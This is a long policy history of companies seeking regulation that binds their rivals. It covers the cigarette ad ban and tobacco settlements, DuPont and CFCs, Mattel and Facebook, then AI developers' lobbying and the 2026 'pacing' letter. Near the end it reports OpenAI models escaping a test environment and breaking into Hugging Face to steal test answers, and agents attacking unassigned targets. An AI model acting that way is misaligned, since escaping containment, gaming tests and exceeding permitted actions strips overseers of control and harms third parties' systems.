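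The $1.5 billion loss that *Settling the Smoke* estimated from 23 dates covers all the government's antismoking policies between 1964 and 1971, not just the broadcast ban. The ban may have reduced that loss without turning it into a gain. The effects differed between companies, depending on their market share, how much they advertised, how much of that was on television and radio, their sales of filter cigarettes and their stocks of tobacco leaf.

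Motta says that profits and share prices rose strongly after the ban, and Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, also found higher profits. The fall in advertising is good evidence of a temporary gain in profit, but it is much less certain that investors expected the gain to last. Some had clearly foreseen the savings, since Smith, Barney estimated them, but event studies conflict, so it is unclear how far share prices reflected that view.

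The makers had other reasons to expect that losing television would not ruin them. Doron points out that cigarette sales in Italy rose by 3.5 percent after an advertising ban in 1962, and that American liquor sales grew steadily without television commercials. He has no document showing that the companies relied on either example, but both were easy to find.

A complete advertising ban might have suited the companies much less. Motta shows that firms can lose from a ban if advertising keeps customers from treating their products as interchangeable, because without it they must compete on price. A Philip Morris manager warned in 1990 that without advertising "price will become the main factor in seizing market share". European tobacco companies lobbied hard against a ban in the 1990s. The American ban let cigarette makers stop paying for television advertising and keep promoting their brands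 in print, so their acceptance of it does not show that they would have welcomed an end to all advertising.

### New brands and competition

Holak and Reddy (1986), in *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban*, compared cigarette demand before and after the ban. They found that smokers became significantly more likely to keep buying the same brand, and that demand responded less to advertising and more to price. They suggest that with fewer commercials, smokers stopped learning about new brands and trying them, which could make the ban a barrier to entry.

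Eckard compared several indirect measures of competition before and after the ban and concluded that the ban had reduced competition. Gallet (1999), in *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior*, used a supply and demand model and found that advertising had stimulated competition before 1971 but had no significant effect on total demand before or after the ban. This supports the idea that the companies had been competing mostly for existing smokers.

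By contrast, Bihari and Seldon (2006) estimated each cigarette manufacturer's market power from 1952 to 1984 and found that the ban reduced it. Market power is the ability to charge more than a competitive price. The studies may conflict partly because they use "competition" to mean different things. If smokers became more loyal to their brands, market shares would change less, and the industry would look less competitive by that measure. If smokers also became more sensitive to price, as Holak and Reddy found, companies would have less market power. Both changes could have happened together, but strong brand loyalty usually makes people less sensitive to price, so this explanation does not fully reconcile the studies.

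The ban did not stop new kinds of cigarettes from succeeding. Cigarettes with 15 milligrams of tar or less had 3.8 percent of the market in 1971, 15.9 percent in 1976 and 56 percent in 1981. The established companies could advertise them heavily in print and sell them through shops that already stocked their other brands. Doron adds that low-tar brands were profitable because they contained much less tobacco, by one 1969 estimate only half as much as earlier popular brands. He counts these profits as a benefit of the ban and the health controversy before it, but the controversy alone could have created the demand for weaker cigarettes.

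A company with no existing brands was in a much worse position, which is why Doron counted the ban as a barrier to entry. But the six large makers already had almost the whole market before the ban, when any company could advertise on television. A newcomer would have had to match their advertising then, and after 1971 it had to win over smokers who seldom saw a new brand advertised. The ban may have replaced one barrier with another, and too few companies tried to enter the market to show which was higher.

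Among the six, the companies that the brokers had expected to save the most were not the main beneficiaries. Philip Morris gained the most market share during the 1970s, led by Marlboro, which smokers already knew well from television. It had been growing before the ban, so its later success cannot all be due to the end of television advertising. Liggett and Myers continued to shrink, although the brokers had forecast one of the largest gains for it. The ban could raise Liggett's profit on each pack by saving it the money spent on commercials, but it also took away the quickest way to revive its brands.

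## Later industries that asked for binding rules, 1986 to 2021

In 1997 the cigarette makers asked for antitrust protection, as they had in 1969, but this time they wanted it to cover much more than television advertising. State attorneys general had been suing them since 1994 to recover the cost of treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. On 20 June 1997 the two sides proposed a national settlement for Congress to turn into law. The makers would pay $368.5 billion in nominal terms over 25 years and accept strict limits on advertising. In return they wanted protection from class actions and punitive damages.

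### The immunity clause of 1997

One clause would have let the makers "jointly confer, coordinate or act in concert" to reduce smoking by children. In testimony to the Senate that October, the Federal Trade Commission (1997) considered three reasons the makers had given for wanting it. They said they might need to agree on how to pass the payments on to smokers, how to deal with shops that sold to children, and how to limit advertising if a court struck down the limits in the statute.

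The commission thought each company could do nearly all of this alone. The companies had always passed on tax increases without any visible agreement, and any of them could stop supplying a shop that broke the law. If the statute limited advertising, each company would obey it, and no antitrust question would arise. Congress had solved the same problem in 1970 by banning cigarette commercials instead of permitting a pact.

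The remaining ground for immunity was that a court might find the advertising limits unconstitutional. The commission called immunity on this ground "premature". It said that if Congress granted it anyway, it should cover only an agreement to keep to the statute's marketing terms, and only after a successful challenge. By March 1998 the Federal Trade Commission's position had hardened. It told the Senate in *Advertising, Marketing and Antitrust Issues in the Global Tobacco Settlement* (1998) that the industry had not shown a need for any exemption.

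The commission's main fear was that companies allowed to discuss smoking by children would end up discussing prices, since the settlement relied partly on higher prices to reduce it. The Federal Trade Commission's *Competition and the Financial Impact of the Proposed Tobacco Settlement* (1997), a staff report, illustrated how much the makers could gain. If they raised prices only enough to cover their payments, the settlement would cost them about $15 billion in after-tax operating profit over 25 years. If closer coordination let them raise prices by twice as much, their profit would be $123 billion higher than in the first case. Relief from advertising was a small part of the possible gain, since the staff assumed that savings on advertising and lawsuits together would come to only 5 cents a pack, against payments of 62 cents.

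The advertising limits would not have cost the cigarette companies much either. The economists Bulow and Klemperer explain in *The Tobacco Deal* (1998) that companies compete hard for new smokers because smokers tend to stay with one brand. This competition raises costs and holds down prices until the expected profit from a new smoker is very small, so a rule that reduced the number of new smokers would cost shareholders little.

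Congress never passed the settlement. Its later drafts raised the payments and dropped the protection from lawsuits, and the makers withdrew their support.

### The Master Settlement Agreement

On 23 November 1998 the four largest cigarette makers, Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds, Brown and Williamson, and Lorillard, settled directly with 46 states, having already settled with the other four. They agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years. The agreement banned billboards, advertisements on buses and trains, cartoon characters, branded merchandise and payments to show cigarettes in films. It also limited each company to one brand-name sponsorship a year, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Restrictions on Tobacco Manufacturers*. The companies could still advertise in magazines and use shop displays.

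The tobacco companies now had a joint limit on advertising without a federal law or an antitrust exemption, because each had made its promise to the states. Viscusi and Hersch (2010), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, point out that advertising is a textbook prisoner's dilemma and that the settlement let the companies legally limit it together, which they could not have done by private agreement.

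Their figures, in 2005 dollars, show that the companies cut spending on everything except price offers from about $1.9 billion in 1998 to $0.8 billion in 2005. Spending on discounts, coupons and free packs doubled from $6.1 billion to $12.2 billion, rising from roughly 26 cents to 64 cents for every pack sold in the country. Some of this increase only offset higher list prices, so it overstates how much harder the companies were competing. But competition did shift to price to some extent, as a Philip Morris manager had predicted in 1990. Price discounts still made up 93.4 percent of marketing spending in 2019, according to *Trends in Overall and Menthol Market Shares of Leading Cigarette Brands*.

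### Manufacturers that had not joined

Because the payments depended on current sales rather than past misconduct, they worked like a tax, which came to about 40 cents a pack with the four earlier settlements included. Smokers paid most of it through higher prices. A manufacturer outside the agreement could have undercut the others by the full amount, so the makers and the states designed three provisions to prevent this.

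First, small companies that joined within about three months paid nothing on sales up to their 1998 market share or 125 percent of their 1997 share, whichever was higher. Second, each state passed an escrow law that required companies that stayed out to deposit a similar sum for every cigarette they sold. The state held the money for 25 years in case it won a lawsuit against the company. Third, a state that failed to enforce its escrow law could lose part of its income from the agreement. If the companies in the agreement lost more than two percentage points of the market because of it, they could cut their payments by 3 percent for each point beyond two, so a loss of five points would mean a cut of 9 percent.

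Jeremy Bulow, who by then ran the FTC's economics bureau, argued in a speech that the escrow laws would drive the outsiders out of business. He also thought the exemption for small companies would weaken competition, because the large makers could raise prices knowing their small rivals had little reason to grow past the exempt amount. Liggett, the smallest of the established makers, threatened to stay out and flood the market with cheap cigarettes. Philip Morris then agreed to pay it $300 million for three declining brands with sales of $40 million a year, with half the payment due as soon as Liggett signed.

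The outsiders nevertheless grew. Two cigarette importers sued New York, claiming that its escrow law enforced a cartel. Judge Hellerstein (2009) set out the market data in *Freedom Holdings, Inc. v. Cuomo*. The table gives market shares in percent and average payments per carton of 200 cigarettes.

| | 1999 | 2003 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the four original makers | 93.9 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
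| Share of companies that joined later | 4.4 | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Share of outsiders | 1.6 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Payment by the original makers | $3.91 | $4.21 | $5.31 |
| Deposit by outsiders | $1.94 | $3.90 | $5.02 |

At first the outsiders deposited only half as much per carton as the large makers paid. They could also reclaim much of their deposits by selling in only a few states. A company that sold all its cigarettes in New York could get back about 87 percent of its deposit, because the state's refund rule assumed national sales. New York and other states began closing this loophole in 2003. The outsiders' share then fell, though partly because the largest of them joined the agreement in 2004.

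Hellerstein dismissed the importers' case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Freedom Holdings, Inc. v. Cuomo* (2010), an opinion by Judge Raggi. The figures show that Bulow's prediction about the outsiders was wrong, but they do not show what the large makers wanted, since firms seeking only relief would also have asked for the payments to apply to everyone. Yet the escrow laws also applied to new companies that could not have harmed anyone in the past, and Viscusi and Hersch note that no such company took part in the negotiations.

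Cigarette sales fell by 24 percent between 1997 and 2007. The settlement accounts for some of the decline because it raised prices, but twenty states also raised their cigarette taxes by a dollar or more a pack in the decade after 1998. The states spent only 3.5 percent of the settlement money they received up to 2005 on tobacco control. The cigarette makers did not get the legal peace they had hoped for, because juries awarded enormous damages to individual smokers and in class actions in the following years.

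### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris then began to support a law that would give the agency that authority. According to *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Redhead and Burrows, 2007), the bill came out of months of negotiations that tried to balance the interests of public health groups and Philip Morris, and both sides backed it. The House gave its final approval in June 2009 by 307 votes to 97 (The Washington Times, 2009).

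The law let the FDA set standards for cigarettes and restrict their marketing. To sell a new cigarette, a company now had to show that the product was either suitable for the protection of public health or substantially equivalent to one already on sale in February 2007. Philip Morris had about 51 percent of the market and Reynolds about 28 percent, according to Investor's Business Daily, so a rule that made it harder for smokers to change brands would help Philip Morris most. A Reynolds spokeswoman said in CSP Daily News' *Obama Bound* that a company in a shrinking market can grow only by taking smokers from another, which requires marketing. A Reynolds spokesman called the measure the "most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades" in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*.

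Philip Morris said it wanted certainty and a reputation as the most responsible manufacturer, and this is probably partly true. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* traces the company's change of course to its legal losses and the collapse of public support in the late 1990s. But the industry had just avoided FDA regulation by winning in court, so fear of the agency cannot explain why Philip Morris asked for regulation. Its rivals also faced lawsuits and hostile public opinion, and they opposed the bill. Market position better explains the difference. In August 2009 Reynolds and Lorillard sued to overturn the law's advertising limits, and Philip Morris did not join them. The courts struck down a rule that would have confined most advertisements to black text on a white background.

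Ten years later Philip Morris still had about half of the cigarette market, which is consistent with its rivals' prediction that the law would freeze market shares. But its share had also been 49 percent in 1997 and 2005, so the law may have changed little. Reynolds grew mainly by buying Lorillard in 2015. Electronic cigarettes were a larger threat to Philip Morris, and the FDA did not bring them under the law until 2016. Its parent company, Altria, paid $12.8 billion for a 35 percent stake in the e-cigarette maker Juul in 2018 and lost almost all of it.

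The benefit to public health is also hard to measure. *Compromise or Capitulation?*, a 2009 critique, criticized the law for barring states from setting their own product standards and giving the industry many grounds to sue over new rules. Adult smoking fell by 0.3 percentage points a year from 2004 to 2012 and by 0.6 from 2013 to 2019. *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?* links the faster decline to the spread of vaping, which owed little to the 2009 law.

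### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont, the American chemical company, made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the high-altitude ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while most European producers carried on. For several years afterwards, DuPont opposed further limits and did little work on substitutes.

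In September 1986 DuPont changed its position and called for a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, and environmental lawyers had sued to make the American government regulate. DuPont therefore might face a second American rule that did not bind its foreign competitors. It also needed a rule to sell substitutes, which would cost several times as much as CFCs. Customers would not buy them while any producer still sold the cheaper gas.

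The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In early March 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs altogether. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused, saying that the evidence did not justify such drastic cuts. Less than two weeks later a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out production.

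James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argue that DuPont supported the limits because it expected to profit from substitutes. It had the money and research staff to develop them faster than smaller producers could, so the rule would be a way to raise rivals' costs. Heckert's refusal counts against a settled plan to end CFCs, since a company with such a plan had every reason to accept the senators' invitation. The expected profit better explains why DuPont could afford to accept limits when the evidence changed.

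Buyers of refrigerators and air conditioners paid for the change through more expensive gases and new equipment. Limits on production also made the remaining CFCs more valuable to the companies allowed to make them. Congress took back part of that gain by taxing CFCs from 1990, at first by $1.37 a pound. DuPont had to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in substitutes, so the substitutes' higher prices do not by themselves show that it gained overall. The public benefit is much clearer. Rich countries had almost stopped making CFCs by 1996, and ozone over most of the world is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, according to a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment.

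### Mattel and toy testing

In the summer of 2007 Mattel, the largest American toy maker, recalled millions of toys made in China because of lead paint or loose magnets. That September the big toy makers asked the federal government to require safety testing of every toy sold in the country. Parents could not tell a safe toy from a dangerous one, so each recall also hurt sales of other companies' toys. A government requirement might restore parents' confidence faster than Mattel's own promises could.

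Congress was already preparing to act. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which President Bush signed in August 2008, set strict limits on lead and required independent laboratory testing of children's products. It let a manufacturer use its own laboratory instead if the Consumer Product Safety Commission agreed that the staff were protected from management pressure. The commission approved seven of Mattel's laboratories in 2009.

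Any company could apply, but only a large one could afford to run a laboratory. Testing a kind of toy also cost the same however many were sold, so the expense was hardest on workshops that sold only a few hundred of each. Small makers of wooden and handmade toys, few of which had ever had a lead problem, protested that the law would ruin them. The commission postponed much of the testing, and in 2011 Congress eased the rules for companies with annual sales of $1 million or less.

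Mattel clearly gained an advantage in testing costs, but there is little evidence that this increased its sales or profit. Its recalls had forced it to seek a public guarantee, much as *The Jungle* had forced the meat packers. The in-house provision suggests that it also took care to keep its own costs down. Toy recalls of all kinds fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 34 in 2011. Much of the independent testing had not begun by then, so the lead limits and the companies' fear of another scandal probably contributed more to the decline.

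### Facebook and internet rules

In a *Washington Post* article in March 2019, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked governments for new rules on harmful content, elections, privacy and the transfer of data between services. A year earlier the public had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook was negotiating with the FTC over the affair when the article appeared, and agreed to a $5 billion penalty in July 2019.

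Zuckerberg made a more specific proposal to Congress in March 2021. American law generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post, and he suggested that large platforms should keep this protection only if they had adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful material. Facebook already had such systems and employed tens of thousands of people on safety and security, so the condition would have cost it little. Smaller competitors objected that they could not do the same. But Zuckerberg also said that the standard should vary with a platform's size, which a company that mainly wanted to burden small rivals would be unlikely to propose.

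Nothing on his list would have limited acquisitions, even though the FTC and most of the states had sued in December 2020 to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Rules on content would have given Facebook a standard to cite when critics blamed it for leaving a post up or taking it down, without breaking up the company.

Congress passed none of these rules, so they cost nobody anything and Facebook gained nothing from them. The closest evidence comes from Europe's General Data Protection Regulation of 2018, which Zuckerberg had recommended as a model for other countries. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors soon after the regulation took effect. Websites dropped small suppliers more often, which increased the relative shares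 of Google and Facebook. The overall change had faded by the end of 2018, so this advantage may have been brief.

| Case | Likeliest motive | Did the rule serve its public purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco settlement proposed in 1997 | Fear of lawsuits | Congress did not pass it |
| Master Settlement Agreement, 1998 | Fear of lawsuits, with some exclusion | Partly, by raising prices |
| Philip Morris and the 2009 law | Exclusion, with some fear of lawsuits | Uncertain |
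| DuPont, 1986 to 1988 | Fear of an American-only rule, and relief | Yes |
| Mattel, 2007 to 2008 | Fear of losing customers' trust, with some exclusion | Probably, at a high cost to small makers |
| Facebook, 2019 to 2021 | Fear of harsher measures | Congress passed no such rule |

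## AI developers' calls for regulation, 2023 to August 2026

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a much stricter rule than Zuckerberg had proposed to Congress two years earlier. Altman proposed regulating AI through a federal agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023).

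### A licence in Washington and an exemption in Brussels

According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham described an agency that could put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence, and OpenAI's Altman agreed that it should have that power. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, did not think a new agency was needed.

Six days later Altman and two of his co-founders suggested in a company blog post that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability could grow each year. This was an early version of what developers in 2026 called pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth without stopping development. That month Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, also endorsed licensing the most capable models. Google preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, with a central agency to advise them.

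OpenAI had asked for something quite different while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, which puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents released by the European Commission to show that OpenAI argued in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the same result. They wanted the duties to fall on companies that put a general model to a risky use, rather than on the often larger companies that built it.

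OpenAI also asked the EU to drop an amendment covering systems whose output could pass for human work. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left the amendment out and gave the makers of large general models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," a campaigner at European Digital Rights told Perrigo. But bigger companies had asked for much of it too, so OpenAI's influence is hard to measure.

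OpenAI sent the lobbying paper eight months before Altman's hearing, and it concerned systems weaker than those he wanted to license, so it does not prove that his testimony was insincere. In May 2023, the month of the hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He took this back within days, but the remark is harder to reconcile with his testimony than the paper is.

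Meta, which released its main models for anyone to download, wanted an exemption for open-source systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025). The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, found no public record of lobbying on the act by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and Meta refused.

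### The state bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to write and follow safety plans and undergo outside audits. It would also have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it would hinder innovation and drive research abroad, and Google argued that safety rules should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

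Anthropic first asked California legislators to change their AI safety bill by dropping a planned AI safety agency and limiting the state's power to act before a model had done any harm. The legislators largely agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he admitted to doubts. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author favoured the bill, counts this letter as support, but it was much weaker than an endorsement.

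Astral Codex Ten points out that three of the biggest AI companies, OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed SB 1047, even though many of the bill's other opponents had called it a plot by big AI companies to capture their regulator. Their opposition is good evidence that the three did not expect to profit from the bill, though they might still have welcomed a different rule.

After the veto, state legislators turned to bills that relied more on disclosure and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Legislators raised the annual revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which exempted all but the largest companies, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

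The developers had already promised to do much of this. In a California State Senate press release, the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, said it turned their voluntary commitments into law to "establish a level playing field". A company that intends to keep such a promise loses little from a law that requires its rivals to do the same.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI took no public position on the bill, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), but it wrote to Newsom asking California to "harmonize" with federal and global rules. Under its proposal, a developer could satisfy the state by signing the EU code or by working with the federal government's AI testing centre. OpenAI was already doing both, so it would not have had to do anything new. Meta gave the bill mild praise only after the legislature had passed it.

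Google left the argument over SB 53 to TechNet, a trade association. The Future of Life Institute says TechNet opposed the bill, while a California State Assembly analysis lists it as opposed unless amended. A trade association's position is weaker evidence of a company's view than the company's own letter, because members can disagree with it. A company can also oppose a bill through an association without using its own name.

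New York's RAISE Act, another disclosure law, met similar opposition in 2025. Tech:NYC, which represents Google, Microsoft, Meta and others, campaigned against it, and another association whose members include Google and Meta asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it. She signed an amended version in December.

AI companies, executives and investors spent money on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political committee announced in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a disclosure law. Brockman's money was not OpenAI's, but he was funding a campaign against the sponsor of a disclosure law although his company had asked for a licensing agency in 2023. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into two committees of its own.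 In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

### One national standard or an outside enforcer

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on states and cities enforcing laws aimed at AI. Senators made the clause a condition for receiving federal broadband money so that it would fit the rules for budget bills. In July they voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

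OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted federal law to override state AI laws, and lobbyists acting for Microsoft also pushed for the ten-year bar on such laws. They argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow innovation. In May 2025, Altman returned to the Senate and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) noted was very different from his 2023 testimony.

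Amodei opposed the bar in a *New York Times* essay and called for a federal transparency standard, with state laws to fill the gap until Congress passed one. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* replied that his plan would protect Anthropic from competition. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, one of the critics quoted in the article, objected that the leading state proposals went well beyond transparency and that some included audits and criminal penalties.

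Three months later, when it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic said that frontier safety was "best addressed at the federal level". Anthropic had earlier objected to removing state laws while there was no federal law to replace them, so its position looks fairly consistent, though the Future of Life Institute treats the statement as a change.

Companies that ask for "federal regulation" may want a single national standard, or they may want an outside enforcer to restrain their rivals. Suppose fifty states each required a safety report that cost $1 million to prepare. Replacing them with a single national report would save each developer $49 million, but all of them could go on training models as fast as before. An outside enforcer could make every developer hold back a dangerous model, including those that would rather release it. A weak federal law, or a ban on state laws with nothing in their place,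 would satisfy a company that wants a single standard but would not help one that wants its rivals restrained.

By this test, Altman asked for an outside enforcer in 2023, while OpenAI, Google and Meta asked for one national standard in 2025. SB 53 falls in between because it requires developers to follow their published plans but lets them decide what the plans say. The table compares what each company asked for with its record on bills.

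| | Asked for | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Overriding state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licensing agency (2023), one national standard (2025) | Opposed | Asked for other commitments to count instead | No known position before passage | For |
| Google | Existing regulators (2023), one national standard (2025) | Opposed | Trade group sought changes | Trade groups opposed | For |
| Microsoft | Licensing (2023) | No known position | No known position | Trade group opposed | Lobbyists for |
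| Meta | One national standard (2025) | Opposed | Mild praise after passage | Trade groups opposed | For |
| Anthropic | Transparency law (2025), power to block releases (2026) | Sought changes, then cautious support | Supported | No known position before passage | Against |

No company in the table gave full support to SB 1047, the only one of these bills that went much beyond disclosure. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, did support it. OpenAI could say it had always wanted federal rules, but Altman had stopped asking for the licence by 2025, when the company was asking Congress to override the states.

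### Amodei's case for blocking a release

In June 2026 Anthropic began to ask for an outside enforcer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that disclosure had been the right policy while nobody knew what form the dangers would take, because a detailed law would probably have missed them. He thought this had changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found serious security flaws in widely used software.

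Amodei modelled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. A qualified third party would have to test any AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three risks. The government could block a model or have it withdrawn if the risk was unacceptable. The tester could be a public agency or a private body that the government licenses and inspects. Amodei also wanted protection against political favouritism, strong security for the models and prompt reports of incidents.

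A rule like this would restrict Anthropic at least as much as any other developer, since its own model was the main example of the danger. Nothing on Amodei's list depends on overriding state laws.

His account of the earlier years is open to question. He writes that transparency measures "have felt like all that was possible", but in 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that went beyond transparency, after Anthropic helped to soften it. He also says that Anthropic helped to pass the RAISE Act, but his co-founder Jack Clark criticised that bill in June 2025, and the Future of Life Institute still listed no Anthropic position on it that November.

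Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) compares the plans that other companies published in July. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, that would test models before release. Testing would be voluntary at first, and the body's reviews might later become binding, which would introduce an outside enforcer in stages. Mark Zuckerberg argued that the best safeguard was to give everyone access to powerful AI.

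Microsoft and Nvidia organised a letter, dated 24 July, defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies that signed it, including OpenAI, which joined late. Anthropic did not sign. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so any limit on open-weight models has to apply before release.

### Pacing the Frontier

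Four days later, employees of the same competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter warning that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked only that the US government back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", and did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

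According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), the letter had 1,134 signatories at publication. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. A copy of that day's list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Only 18 worked elsewhere, including at least one at Microsoft. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324.

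Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies. The blogger thezvi quotes both statements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter's wording. Google and Meta employees signed without any reported endorsement from their employers.

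The signatures do not show what most employees thought. About 10 percent of employees at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind had signed, according to an estimate based on LinkedIn headcounts that thezvi reproduces. But many signatories were senior researchers who knew how fast the work was going.

The letter said that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma". The same problem had kept each cigarette maker advertising on television. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the companies therefore wanted a neutral, government-backed body that could check that a slowdown was happening and hold everyone to the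 same rules at the same time.

The letter was a preliminary request for an outside enforcer. It contained no specific limit or date, so a company could endorse it without committing itself to anything. In 1969, by contrast, the cigarette makers named the advertising they would give up and the month they would stop.

Two recent events had made the subject urgent. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. The Trump administration had also begun to restrict new models, with few published rules, suspending access to two Anthropic models for several weeks and delaying the full release of an OpenAI model. Companies facing such restrictions have a reason to want a predictable process even if they do not want to slow down, but the letter asked for nothing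 that would have made releases easier.

### Objections to the letter

The most common complaint was that the signatories could just stop. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) collects several versions, including an accusation of virtue signalling from inside Google DeepMind. OpenAI had paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, so a developer can stop briefly without its rivals' agreement. But a developer loses much less from a short pause after an accident than from a year of deliberate delay, and the prisoner's dilemma is about the long delay.

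The AI Daily Brief's own criticism is harder to answer. It was that the signatories, who were chief scientists, founders and a chief executive, could have proposed a date, draft criteria or a coalition. One signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, partly agreed. He wrote beside his name that developers should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

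Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the letter understated the danger. He wanted it to include an option to stop, and called "pace" a weasel word. In thezvi's view, the letter drew so many signatures because its wording was mild, and would have lost many of them if it had said "stop".

Other critics suspected the companies' motives. The policy analyst Adam Thierer called it outrageous for the two leading developers to seek global limits on their whole industry, and argued that these limits would not hold back China. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, had already warned of "companies seeking regulatory capture" in a statement to Axios (*Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). He was responding to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that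 matched some of the best American ones at a lower cost.

In August Sacks attacked Amodei's testing plan as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the US state offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues for approval and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same rules, according to Fortune (2026). His point about China is a stronger objection to pacing AI development than to testing models. The United States could require tests of any model sold there, including a Chinese one, although it could not easily stop people from downloading an untested model. It cannot slow down a developer in Beijing unless China agrees.

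## AI developers ask for a mandate to slow down, September to December 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the slowdown that the July letter had only asked governments to prepare for. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. Second, in the break-in at Hugging Face, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could hijack computers across the whole internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show researchers how a dangerous one behaves, but that an extra year or two of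 study with the models of 2026 could greatly reduce the risk.

### Four companies agree in nine hours

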